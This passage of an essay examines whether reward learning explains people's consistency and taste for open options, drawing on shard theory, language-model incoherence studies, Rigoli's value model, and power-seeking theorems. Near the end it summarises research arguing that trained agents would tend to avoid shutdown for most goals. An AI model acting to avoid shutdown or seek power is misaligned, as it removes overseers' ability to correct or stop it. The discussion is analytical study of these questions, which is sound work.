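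Arkes and colleagues then asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues considered only one worth a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke a basic rule of probability, but the bets were hypothetical.

The lack of evidence for a cost doesn't show that inconsistency has none. Many researchers may have thought the cost too obvious to test, and others may have found nothing and not published. People might also avoid exploitation in daily life because most shops don't offer them the cycles of trades that would exploit inconsistent preferences. They would then lose little, but they would also have little chance to learn to be consistent. Among Dutch households, the link between wealth and consistent choices suggests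 a cost, but it doesn't show whether consistency leads to wealth or the reverse.

The review's most relevant result on consistency over time, however, comes from Berg, Eckel and Johnson, who gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems and measured in three ways whether their preferences were consistent over time. People who violated consistency over time and expected utility theory earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. This casts doubt on the idea that being consistent automatically earns people more money. But it doesn't show that abandoning their plans does, because some of the consistent people may have been consistently impatient, and they would earn less than people who sometimes wait.

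### When incoherence does no harm

Some apparent inconsistencies come from following a sensible policy. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. The second apple reverses his choice between taking an apple and taking nothing, which breaks a common axiom of choice. Yet he follows the same rule of good manners both times, and training him to satisfy the axiom would make him less polite.

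An animal may even survive better if its choices are intransitive, meaning that it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Houston, McNamara and Steer modelled an animal in winter that must choose where to feed while avoiding both starvation and predators. Its energy reserves could rise to 40 units, and it starved if they fell to zero. With reserves between 15 and 38, its best choices among three feeding places were intransitive. Evolution would then favour these choices because they improve survival, even though they violate the axioms of rational choice.

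A person's judgments can also be consistent without being accurate, or the reverse. Someone comparing two investments might look only at the most important difference between them and ignore the rest. This shortcut can produce intransitive choices, but Arkes and colleagues report that it is often more accurate than weighing every factor when there are few past cases to learn from. A learner rewarded for being right could therefore end up with the shortcut and its occasional contradictions. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied what 125 academics, almost all economists, believed about a screening test for prostate cancer. They found no correlation between how consistent these beliefs were and how accurate they were, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. However, the men's beliefs did not explain whether they took the test, so false or inconsistent beliefs would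 not have done them much harm in this setting.

Checking for contradictions also takes time. A person with 3,000 beliefs about the people she knows would have 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs to check. Arkes and colleagues put this at more than six years of eight-hour days at one second per pair, but the correct figure is about 156 such days. That is still most of a working year, and checking pairs would miss any contradiction that involves three beliefs at once. A person with limited time should fix the contradictions that matter and tolerate the rest. On this point, the evidence fits Bratman's picture better than the idea that minds tend towards full coherence.

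### Do more capable minds become more coherent?

If learning removes inconsistency because it leads to worse results, we might expect minds that have learned more to be more coherent. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested this informally with a survey. One group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. The more intelligent a thing seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second. But the survey is better evidence of people's impressions than of how coherent these minds are, since people may think an ant coherent because they have never looked closely at what it does.

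He and his colleagues then tried to measure incoherence in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models answer the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence of errors = variance / error

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10 and a model gives 13 every time, its squared error is 9 and its incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0. If it gives 9 half the time and 11 the other half, its squared error is only 1, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model can therefore become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

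Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from scatter. This was partly because harder questions require more reasoning. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, scatter still accounted for a larger share of the errors in the longer ones, although both were about equally accurate.

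Within one family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

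These results count against a simple rule that greater capability brings greater coherence, but they don't show that training makes models more erratic overall. Hägele and colleagues measure scatter as a share of error, and that share can rise while total scatter falls. They also tested models from 2025, so later models may behave differently. Their tasks had clear right answers, unlike a choice between surgery and music.

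Another problem with applying this work to people is that the models answered each time without remembering their earlier answers, so they had no chance to stick to them. A person who had to choose a career afresh every morning, with no memory of the day before, might be erratic too. Human consistency over time depends on remembering a decision and treating it as settled. Averaging the models' answers reduced the scatter in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but people can't average their career choices this way. As Hägele and colleagues note, an agent in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again.

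In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, and reported that the choices of larger models fitted a single utility function better. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' findings, because a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still make scattered mistakes when it works towards one of them. But forcing a model to choose can hide a preferential gap. As Thornley argued, an agent that must choose will choose something even when it prefers neither option, and to tell a gap from indifference we would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

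Neither study can isolate the effect of learning from reward, because the language models in both were first trained on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing is full of people who keep promises, regret abandoned plans and admire steadiness. A model might give consistent answers because it imitates such people, even if inconsistency never reduced its reward. The small models that Hägele and colleagues trained were given no human text, but they learned by imitating a procedure, without rewards for their own choices. A cleaner test would train agents from scratch on reward alone, in some worlds where abandoning a plan greatly reduced their reward and in others where it reduced it only slightly. The researchers could then move both groups to a new world with no penalty for changing course, and see whether the first group still kept to its plans.

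## What does shard theory predict about consistency?

Shard theory doesn't need to assume that someone cares about consistency to explain why she would settle on one career. It has more trouble explaining why she doesn't reconsider her choice whenever her surroundings change, or why the thought of drifting would bother her.

### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the theory in a series of essays that make some strong assumptions about the brain. They assume that the genome builds simple reward circuits, which respond to things like sugar on the tongue, but leaves the cortex, where people do most of their thinking, to learn almost everything. The cortex learns partly from reward and partly by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. Neuroscientists call this kind of prediction predictive processing. It builds up the world-model, and CHAI lists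 it among the theory's starting points. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope added that the genome does fix the layout of the cortex at birth, but that this layout contains little information about how to behave.

If these assumptions are right, evolution can't have directly given people a wish for a steady career. The concept of a career forms in slightly different neurons in every brain, so the genome can't attach a reward to the thought of keeping one career. People would have to learn to care about it, though crude inborn rewards might help. Critics object that many values are partly heritable, but genes could also influence values by changing how people learn.

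Pope and Turner's main example is a small child who tastes juice. The sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever he was doing and thinking just before, such as reaching for a pouch he could see. At first, the resulting shard mostly just makes him reach when he sees a pouch. As his world-model improves, he remembers the pouch behind him and turns round. Later, he knows there is juice in the kitchen and goes to look for it.

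Credit assignment can be crude and still work. The overview *Shard Theory* suggests that the brain might strengthen every computation that began in the last 30 seconds. This would strengthen a random twitch along with the reach, but only the reach would keep leading to juice and so keep gaining strength.

Once the child can imagine the future, his shards influence which plans he adopts. Pope and Turner call this bidding. When he imagines a plan that ends in juice, the juice shard becomes active and makes him more likely to carry it out. If another shard responds to his mother's company, the two together may lead him to ask her to come to the kitchen with him. "Bidding" is only a metaphor for how these influences add up, and a shard needn't contain any information about the others.

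Values also affect which plans come to mind. In Pope's example, people wondering how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters, not of an explosion that would throw her clear. Similarly, a surgeon may stay in surgery for years and look loyal to her career without ever comparing it with another, because every plan she thinks of includes operating.

### Why shards resist change

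People sometimes avoid a reward because of how it would change them. In one of the overview's examples, a student turns down the best law school that admitted her because she fears it would feed an egotistical streak she dislikes in herself. She expects the rewards of that life to strengthen the streak until her other values have little influence on her choices, so she stays away while they are still strong enough to override it. The overview gives the same explanation for why most people don't take heroin, although they know how rewarding it is.

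An established shard can also block a habit that has already brought a reward. The forum user peligrietzer, in *peligrietzer s shortform*, imagines trying ketamine before studying mathematics. The reward directly strengthens the habit. But he also learns from the experiment what the drug would do to his studying, and his strong shard for studying mathematics then blocks the habit. If this is right, people can try new things fairly freely without losing their old values, and without much deliberate reflection.

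This part of the theory predicts some steadiness. A medical student who spends a summer in an orchestra and loves it may still refuse a second summer because she sees that it would end her training. But the mechanism protects whichever shards are already strong, so it could equally keep a drinker away from a clinic. Ruthenis complains that shards alone would make people too rigid. The mechanism is also selective, so it doesn't explain a general wish to keep to one's plans. Pope remarks that people want to stay good but don't mind whether they end up better at programming in Python or in JavaScript.

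### Two careers and one vote

Suppose the young woman who could become either a surgeon or a violinist has a medicine shard and a music shard, both built up from years of small rewards. Each responds strongly to the thought of a finished career of its own kind. Each also responds a little to a finished career of the other kind, since a surgeon can afford a good violin and a violinist can play for patients. Neither responds to the thought of switching back and forth for ever, because she would then never qualify as a surgeon or win a place in an orchestra. One evening at home, with both shards fully active, she considers four plans:

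| Plan | Music shard's bid | Medicine shard's bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A career in music | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| A career in medicine | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Medicine, with music at weekends | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Constant switching | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses medicine with music at weekends, though none of these numbers represents a wish to be consistent. Constant switching loses because both shards respond to things that take years to finish. It would still lose if each shard scored the other career at zero, since either career would then total 10.

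The example also suggests why people don't mind being inconsistent about lunch. A pizza is just as good the day after a hot dog, so someone with a shard for each loses nothing by alternating. On this account, we would expect people to be consistent where half-finished projects are worth little, and changeable elsewhere. That fits the contrast between marriage and lunch better than a general drive for consistency does.

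But the result depends on the numbers. If both shards responded mainly to the excitement of learning something new, constant switching might get 8 from each, or 16 in all, and she would never settle. Pope and Turner would need to work out from her past rewards which kind of shards she has. The overview describes this as the aim of the research programme and as work still to be done.

### The same vote on Saturday

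So far, both shards have been fully active. Now suppose that the medicine shard has only a fifth of its usual strength when she is at a rehearsal, and that the music shard has only a fifth of its strength when she is in the hospital. The totals become:

| Plan | Saturday, at a rehearsal | Monday, in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A career in music | 10.4 | 4 |
| A career in medicine | 4 | 10.4 |
| Medicine, with music at weekends | 6.8 | 10 |
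| Constant switching | 0 | 0 |

A woman resolves on Saturday to become a musician and on Monday to become a surgeon. She rejects constant switching both times, but she will keep switching because each shard's preference for a long career doesn't stop her from reconsidering which career to pursue.

She may be able to foresee this. If she knows on Saturday that she will change her mind on Monday, she knows that a career in music isn't really available to her. Resigning from the hospital would only start another round of switching, which neither shard favours. So a good enough world-model could make her hesitate. But to follow any plan for years, she also needs some way to control what she will do in other moods.

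### Hiding the Oreo

One way is to control the setting. While interviewing Pope, Daniel Filan gave the example of someone who keeps Oreos out of reach because she knows she would eat them. Pope replied that this would be pointless for someone who assigned one fixed value to biscuits and another to fitness. It makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a shard that is otherwise inactive, because the shards that are active while she plans her week can then steer her away from seeing one. The would-be surgeon might avoid rehearsals before her exams for the same reason.

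Another way is to bargain. The wiki entry *Shard Theory* suggests that sophisticated shards behave as though negotiating with one another, which might explain why people act against their own better judgement. According to the overview, capable shards may look for a common policy that each will follow whenever it is active. Medicine with music at weekends could be such a policy. It scores 5 for the music shard and 9 for the medicine shard, while constant switching scores 0 for both.

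The bargain is fragile, though, because the music shard is almost in sole charge on Saturday. If she could undo on Monday whatever she did on Saturday, the music shard would gain nothing by breaking the bargain. But if a single email could end her medical career for good, the music shard would get 10 instead of 5. Bargaining should therefore protect her from reversible changes of mind, but not from irreversible ones she makes while the music shard dominates. A long notice period might do more to keep her in medicine than the bargain would.

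The overview also says that when shards bargain badly, a person may swing between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Bargaining can therefore explain both keeping a plan and abandoning it, unless someone can predict how well a person's shards will bargain. Shard theorists also still have to explain how shards acquire the ability to bargain. The overview treats a simple shard as little more than a trigger for a fixed sequence of actions, but a shard that can predict the others and make deals with them already has much of what Ruthenis calls a planner.

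### Would the shards agree on one utility function?

Some people expect this bargaining to end in full coherence. In an online discussion, one shard theorist imagined a mind that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it does worse in life and ends up with fewer of both. The mind would satisfy both shards better if it stopped daydreaming. The theorist thought that many shard-based minds would therefore settle into maximising expected utility, given time and enough ability to change themselves.

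Pope used to think something similar. He told AXRP that he had expected shards to make every beneficial trade and insurance contract with one another, but now thinks this would take far too much computation. To give each shard its proper weight, a mind would have to predict every context it will meet and consult all its shards about each one. Even twenty yes-or-no questions about a woman's future, such as whether she will marry or move abroad, have more than a million (2^20) possible sets of answers.

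The disagreement matters less for careers than it seems to. The would-be surgeon can decide what to do about rehearsals without a policy for a million futures. The theorist who gave the example of dogs and diamonds also expected a mind to become coherent mainly about situations it was likely to face, without wasting effort on strange ones. So both views allow for someone who has settled her career but is still muddled about many other things.

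But neither view predicts how consistent she will be at thirty. "Given time" could mean longer than a human life, and people have limited power to change their own minds. A utility function could also favour variety. Pope adds that researchers can rewrite a neural network as a procedure that minimises some function and gives exactly the same outputs, but still learn nothing about the network's preferences from that function. We can therefore show that a mind fits such a description without learning what it cares about.

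### Learning to dislike drift

Hiding Oreos and making bargains could keep someone to her plan, but she might do both without caring about consistency. Shard theorists can appeal to regret to explain why drifting bothers people. One of them suggested that noticing a bad change in one's own values probably works as a punishment. After enough experiences like this, a habit of trying new things would narrow to trying new things that don't threaten one's present values. That might be why someone can be curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

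Regret of this kind could produce something close to the drive that Ruthenis described. But people can regret losing their old values only if they still partly hold them, so they would learn the least from the largest changes in their values. For example, a surgeon who became a banker may regret the change a good deal if her medicine shard still activates when she passes her old hospital, but not if she loves banking and no longer values medicine.

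The delay between a decision and the regret it causes is another problem. The earlier smile example used a discount factor of 0.9 per step. If each step lasts a month, regret felt ten years after a decision reaches that decision at only 0.9^120 of its full size, or about three millionths. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be about 30%, so the result depends heavily on the discount factor, which nobody has measured for careers. Memory may help, because someone who thinks back to the decision while feeling the regret has both in mind at once.

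As people get older, they become better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. The overview concedes that shard theory has no good account of this kind of learning. Simple inborn reward circuits can't follow that sort of reasoning. The theory therefore does a poor job of explaining how people learn from their largest decisions.

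Pope also suggests that people learn to reward and punish their own thoughts. For example, a shard may become active when someone notices that she is thinking rudely, and push her towards politer thoughts even if she says nothing. If a shard can respond to rude thoughts, another could respond to the thought "I'm giving up again". Someone with such a shard would want to be consistent, rather than just happen to be.

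In the interview, Pope came close to claiming that people do learn such a wish. He said that few people choose food by asking what sort of person they want to be. Filan answered that he was a vegan and did choose food on principle. Pope called him unusual, then tentatively suggested that people tend to learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which leads some to apply the same moral principles to animals as to humans.

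A preference for symmetry might also make someone want this year's decisions to match last year's. But Pope introduced this preference only after Filan raised an awkward case, and didn't say what sort of upbringing would produce it. So shard theory is compatible with a wish for consistency but doesn't yet predict one.

### Too few careers to learn from

A child may drink juice thousands of times, but most people choose a career or a spouse only once or twice. Nobody can learn much by trial and error from so few trials. Suppose that staying in a first career turns out well for 70% of people and leaving it turns out well for 50%. Someone who could try each once would see staying do better 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5) and leaving do better 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). In the other half of cases, she would see no difference. She would therefore probably fail to learn that staying is more likely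 to turn out well. In reality she can't try both, and she often learns how her choice turned out too late to use the result.

This is the hardest objection to the idea that reward teaches people to care about steady careers. Shard theorists can reply that people learn to care about steadiness from smaller commitments. By the age of twenty, someone may have abandoned model aeroplanes, broken promises to friends and practised pieces of music until she could play them. (She may also have been glad of spare options, and so learned to value them.) Pope says that neural networks more easily learn rules whose outputs vary little from one situation to the next. He was explaining why it might not be hard to give an AI a lasting wish to be good, but "finish what you start" is also a simple rule, and someone who learned it from model aeroplanes might apply it to a career in medicine.

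Pope also mentions a result that makes this less certain. Researchers trained language models to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Some models already represented the real relationship between the sentences, but learned to rely on how many words the sentences shared, which worked on the training examples and failed on new ones. A child might similarly learn to finish whatever a teacher will check. She would do well at medical school, where people set exams and supervise her, but might drift once nobody was watching. Researchers could test whether small projects teach people to be steady by checking whether those who finished projects of their own as children keep to their careers better than those who only finished their homework.

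Planning provides a different answer. The young woman could choose between medicine and music without any experience of careers. Her shards grew out of biology lessons and rehearsals, and she knew from her world-model that half-trained surgeons don't operate. She could have learned that from an aunt or a book, without any reward. So people can choose a steady career despite having few episodes to learn from, but the shortage makes it harder to explain why they care about steadiness for its own sake. This answer also relies on the planner that Ruthenis wanted to add to the theory.

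### A network with two goals

Shards are hard to look for in a living person, but researchers can look inside an artificial network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, studied a small network that had already learned, by reinforcement learning, to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. Moving the cheese elsewhere showed which of the two the network had learned.

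The network had learned both goals, and which one it pursued depended on the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in it that tracked where the cheese was. They could influence where the network went by changing a single activation. They concluded that its goals were spread over several parts of the network, with some duplication, and could be redirected.

This supports the claim that a single kind of reward can produce several goals, with the context determining which one guides behavior, but it gives no evidence that such goals become consistent by themselves. The network could head for the cheese in one maze and for the corner in the next, and its training gave it no incentive to reconcile the two. But it didn't remember earlier mazes and never had to give up one long project to begin another, so consistency would not have helped it. One could also describe it as having a single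 conditional goal, such as "go to the corner unless the cheese is close".

Mazeika and colleagues later found greater coherence in larger language models. Those models could have learned it from human writing, so the finding may not count against the idea of a loose collection of context-dependent goals.

### Alexander in the palace

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) starts from assumptions much like shard theory's but describes people as far steadier. In Rigoli's model, basic values are inborn and include food, pain and the admiration of others. Contextual values are things people learn to pursue because they lead to basic values in a particular setting, so they resemble shards. Ultimate values are general aims, such as "conquer land" or "be honest", that work across many settings.

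Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who must choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each aim tells him what to do in each setting. In the palace, for instance, conquest means motivating the nobles and luxury means drinking. The table gives the probability that what he does will be rewarding:

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
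| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agora (the public square) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Alexander asks which aim he should have if he wants to be rewarded. By Bayes' rule,

P(aim | reward) = P(aim) × P(reward | aim) / P(reward)

Suppose he begins with no favourite and expects to spend half his life in the palace and a quarter in each of the other settings. Conquest will then be rewarding with probability 0.65 (¼ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.9), compared with 0.425 for luxury and 0.375 for philosophy. He chooses conquest and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. He also comes to treat conquest as an end in itself and needn't know that he chose it for admiration.

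Shard theory predicts that the palace would strengthen Alexander's taste for luxury, and he might change his mind. Rigoli avoids this by assuming that the brain picks one aim and applies it in every setting. He speculates that people evolved to do this because it saves them from assessing each situation afresh. So Rigoli, a psychologist with no stake in the dispute between Ruthenis and the shard theorists, also had to add structure to explain how learned values produce steady behaviour.

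An extended version of Rigoli's model allows for lapses, because strong cues can make people reconsider. With Rigoli's figures for strong cues, seeing the palace makes Alexander choose as though the palace were about 82% of his life. Luxury then scores about 0.54 and conquest about 0.49, so he chooses to drink. Shard theory and Rigoli's model both predict that cues will trigger lapses, but only Rigoli's model predicts that people will return to the same aim once the cues have gone.

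Rigoli's model also predicts that people will pursue their chosen aim with less energy when the possible aims are almost equally good, and that ultimate values will be less stable in modern societies, where the most effective ways to get basic values keep changing. He reports no experiment that tests either prediction. He also admits that people may not pick a single aim, and that every aim might influence them in proportion to its probability. This would be like the vote between medicine and music, but steadier, because the weights would be the same on Saturday as on Monday.

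### How far does a shard fade?

Whether the would-be surgeon keeps to her plan depends on how much her medicine shard weakens when she is among musicians. If it keeps a fraction s of its strength, then on Saturday medicine with music at weekends scores 5 + 9s and a career in music scores 10 + 2s. She keeps to her plan if s is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Pope and Turner say that context affects which shards are active, but not by how much, so their theory is compatible with both a steady career and a chaotic one.

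Ruthenis was right that shard theory alone doesn't predict the drive for consistency, at least if by that drive he meant caring about being consistent. But people whose values work as shard theory describes can still lead steady lives. They will often choose a settled career when they can think about it with all their values in mind, and they will resist changes that threaten their strongest values.

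Researchers could measure how much shards fade by asking trainee surgeons which career they want, once at the hospital and once in a setting that reminds them of the life they gave up. If the answers hardly differ, the shards alone may be steady enough to keep the trainees in surgery. If the answers differ widely but the trainees stay anyway, something else must be keeping them there, such as a planner, a habit of keeping promises or their contracts.

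## Can reward learning explain the taste for open options?

Reward learning can explain a taste for open options more easily than it can explain a wish to be consistent, because spare options often bring rewards soon enough for people to learn from them. It has more trouble explaining why people pay for options that are worth nothing to them.

### How a learner comes to prefer the larger menu

Suppose a woman walks to one of two villages each morning to buy bread. One village has a single bakery and the other has two. The quality of each bakery's bread varies from day to day, independently of the others, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She looks at the bread before she buys and takes the best loaf.

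In the village with one bakery, her loaf has an average quality of 1/2. In the other village, the better loaf is below some level x only if both loaves are, which has probability x². With n bakeries the probability is xⁿ, and it follows that

average quality of the best of n loaves = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

Two bakeries therefore give her 2/3 on average, and three would give her 3/4. Each extra bakery adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20.

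As she shops, her learned values for the two villages will drift towards 1/2 and 2/3. If the discount factor is 0.9, these values spread back to the roads that lead there as 0.45 and 0.6. She will then take the second road even if it takes up to 0.15 more effort. She can learn this preference without counting the bakeries or having any concept of freedom.

She also doesn't need much experience. After one visit to each village, the village with one bakery will look better to her one time in three, and after ten visits to each, only about one time in twelve. People choose a career too rarely to learn much from doing it, but they face small choices like this thousands of times.

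The second bakery helps only because she finds out how good the bread is before she chooses. If she had to order the night before, she would get 1/2 on average in either village. She would also get 1/2 if both bakeries sold bread from the same oven.

Now suppose one bakery's bread always has a quality of 0.9 and the other's never rises above 0.5. She will always buy from the good bakery, so she will come to value the village at 0.9 whether or not the bad bakery is open. If the bad bakery asked for donations to stay open, she would have no reason to give. Yet in the experiment with the vanishing doors, people kept using up clicks to save rooms they knew were no better than the one they were in.

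### Why pay for an option one will never use?

People may value open options because they overgeneralise. Nobody can learn a separate value for every menu, so people must judge new menus by their resemblance to old ones. Suppose an extra option raised a woman's reward by an average of 1/6 in 80% of her past choices and did nothing in the rest. Its average benefit across all these choices was about 0.13, so in an unfamiliar setting she might give up as much as 0.13 in reward for an extra option, whatever it was really worth.

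Experience may also mislead her about the average. If she throws away a spare key and later locks herself out, she will vividly remember throwing it away, but if she keeps one for twenty years without using it, she will hardly notice the space it takes up. Learning from such uneven feedback would make her value spare options too highly.

But an overgeneralised value should fade as the person learns the new setting. With a learning rate of 0.5, the woman's estimate would fall from 0.13 to about 0.07 after the extra option first proved useless, and to about 0.03 after the second time. In the doors experiment, 50 practice clicks reduced switching only a little. This is evidence against the explanation, but perhaps weak evidence, because a wasted click cost players only a few cents, and the random payments would have made such a small loss hard to notice. A fairer test would let people play for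 several days.

### A bias in learning from one's own choices

Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank proposed another explanation in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (2014). They started from the finding that people prefer things they chose freely to equally good things they had no choice about. In their model, a better-than-expected result affects learning more when the person chose freely.

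Suppose that an option pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. Someone who has to take it will learn to value it at about 0.5. If free choice makes the effect of good results 50% larger and leaves the effect of bad results unchanged, her estimate V will settle where the two balance:

1.5 × 0.5 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × V, so V = 0.6

Value spreads back to earlier situations, so the one where she was free to choose will also seem better than the one where she wasn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, she will value the first at 0.54 and the second at 0.45. She would then give up as much as 0.09 in value for a choice that gains her nothing.

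Cockburn and colleagues found that people favoured freely chosen options only when those options mostly led to good results. This fits their model, since an option that rarely leads to good results gives a learner few pleasant surprises to magnify. A variant of a gene linked to dopamine-based learning also predicted how the effect of choice depended on an option's value. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that the bias is a by-product of credit assignment. When someone acts on her own choice, the mechanism that directs the brain's learning signal to that action may also strengthen the signal.

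Unlike an overgeneralised value, this bias wouldn't fade with practice, because each free choice that went well would renew it. It could therefore explain why people keep paying to make their own decisions. It explains the vanishing doors less well, because all the players were choosing freely, and the model doesn't predict that people will be especially keen to save an option they are about to lose.

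### Pigeons like a second key

Animals also show some preference for free choice. In experiments that the psychologist Charles Catania began publishing in the 1970s, pigeons could peck to gain access to either several keys that produced food or only one. They tended to prefer having several, although the extra keys gave them no more food. Other researchers have found that rats prefer a route to food that offers a choice of paths, and that monkeys also prefer having a choice to having none.

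Pigeons show this taste too, so people don't need culture to acquire at least a simple version of it. It's harder to tell whether the pigeons were born with it. Natural selection could have favoured birds that like having a second source of food, because in the wild they can still eat when one source fails. But laboratory pigeons also have long experience with keys that gave food at some times and not at others, and they could have learned that a second key is useful. Researchers could separate these possibilities by raising birds that never benefit from a second source of food, then offering them the same choice.

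These experiments also covered only the next few seconds. A bird that likes to see two lit keys may not be inclined to keep an option open for next winter, so its preference is very different from a student's decision to keep her savings in case she changes careers.

### The theorem that optimal agents keep options open

Some researchers have tried to show that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep its options open. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), whose lead author, Alex Turner, later helped to develop shard theory. The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent moving between states. Each state has a reward, and the next state depends on the agent's action and sometimes on chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

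Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. To calculate it, they imagine many possible ways of assigning rewards to states, find the best the agent could do under each, and take the average:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (best achievable value from the state − reward of the state itself)

The definition subtracts the reward of the present state because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into something like an average per step. If rewards vary uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the same numbers as for one and two bakeries.

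The theorem rests on a counting argument. Suppose a road forks. The left branch leads only to town A, and the right branch leads to a junction where the traveller can choose B or C. The towns are worth 10, 5 and 0 to her, in some order. There are six possible orders. A is the best town in two of them and B or C is best in the other four, so the right branch is optimal in twice as many orders. The particular numbers don't matter, because swapping A's value with B's or C's turns any order in which A is best into one in which the right branch is best.

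The proof assumes that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, and that the world is finite and the agent can observe it completely. The most general version covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents ignore anything that happens along the way, so they would give no weight to a surgeon's ten years of training. At the other extreme, an agent that cares only about the next step has no general tendency to prefer the branch with more options.

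Even under these conditions, optimal agents don't always go where they would have the most power. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen when, for example, one road reaches three towns but is the longer route to two of them.

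### From optimal agents to learners

People don't act optimally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that policies learned in complex environments are rarely optimal either, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that optimality isn't necessary for these conclusions. The result requires only that we can redirect the agent by changing its settings, for example by swapping the values it gives to two outcomes. If there are several ways to redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one, most settings will lead it to the larger set.

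This condition is easy to meet, so the result is general but provides limited evidence about motives. An agent that picks a town at random also meets it, and will end up in B or C two times in three without wanting anything. A person who drifts through life might also end up somewhere with plenty of options, because there are more such places.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to the case of a learner. They consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either let itself be shut down or carry on. Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. If carrying on lets the agent reach any of n states that it can revisit indefinitely, at least n/(n + 1) of those goals will lead it to avoid shutdown, provided it cares enough about the distant future. With nine such states, the share is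 at least 90%.

The calculation assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely, and that nothing it can reach from the new situation appeared in training. None of these assumptions fits a human upbringing very well. Parents and teachers don't pick children's goals at random, and a young woman deciding on a career has usually met some doctors and musicians. If most people in a town want what the left branch offers, most of them will go left, no matter how many other goals we can imagine.

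*Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* adds that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options, so we can't use the general tendency to predict what the agent will do. The young woman's choice between surgery and music seems to be such a case, because each gives her options that the other takes away.

The theorem has a more basic difficulty in explaining the taste for open options, because its traveller already knows what she wants. If she prefers B, she turns right because the road leads to B, and when she reaches the junction she gives up C without hesitation. She would turn right even if the road to C were closed. An observer who doesn't know her goal may think she is keeping her options open, but she would give up nothing to do so. An agent has reason to give something up for power when it is unsure what it will want, as the medical student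 was in Kreps's theory of menus. The theorem therefore helps explain where agents go, but not why people like having options they don't expect to use.

### Empowerment

An agent could also value options directly. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. They summed up the advice to maximise it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

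They treat the agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world to its own senses. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that could get through:

empowerment = maximum over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent perceives after taking them, and I is the mutual information between the two, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the sequences. If a hundred actions all lead to the same perception, empowerment is zero. When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can bring about.

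In a simple example, an agent on an endless grid can see its own position. At each step it can stay or move one square up, down, left or right. After one step it can be in any of 5 squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13 squares, so its two-step empowerment is about 3.7 bits. At the end of a corridor in a maze, where it can only stay or go back, its one-step empowerment is 1 bit.

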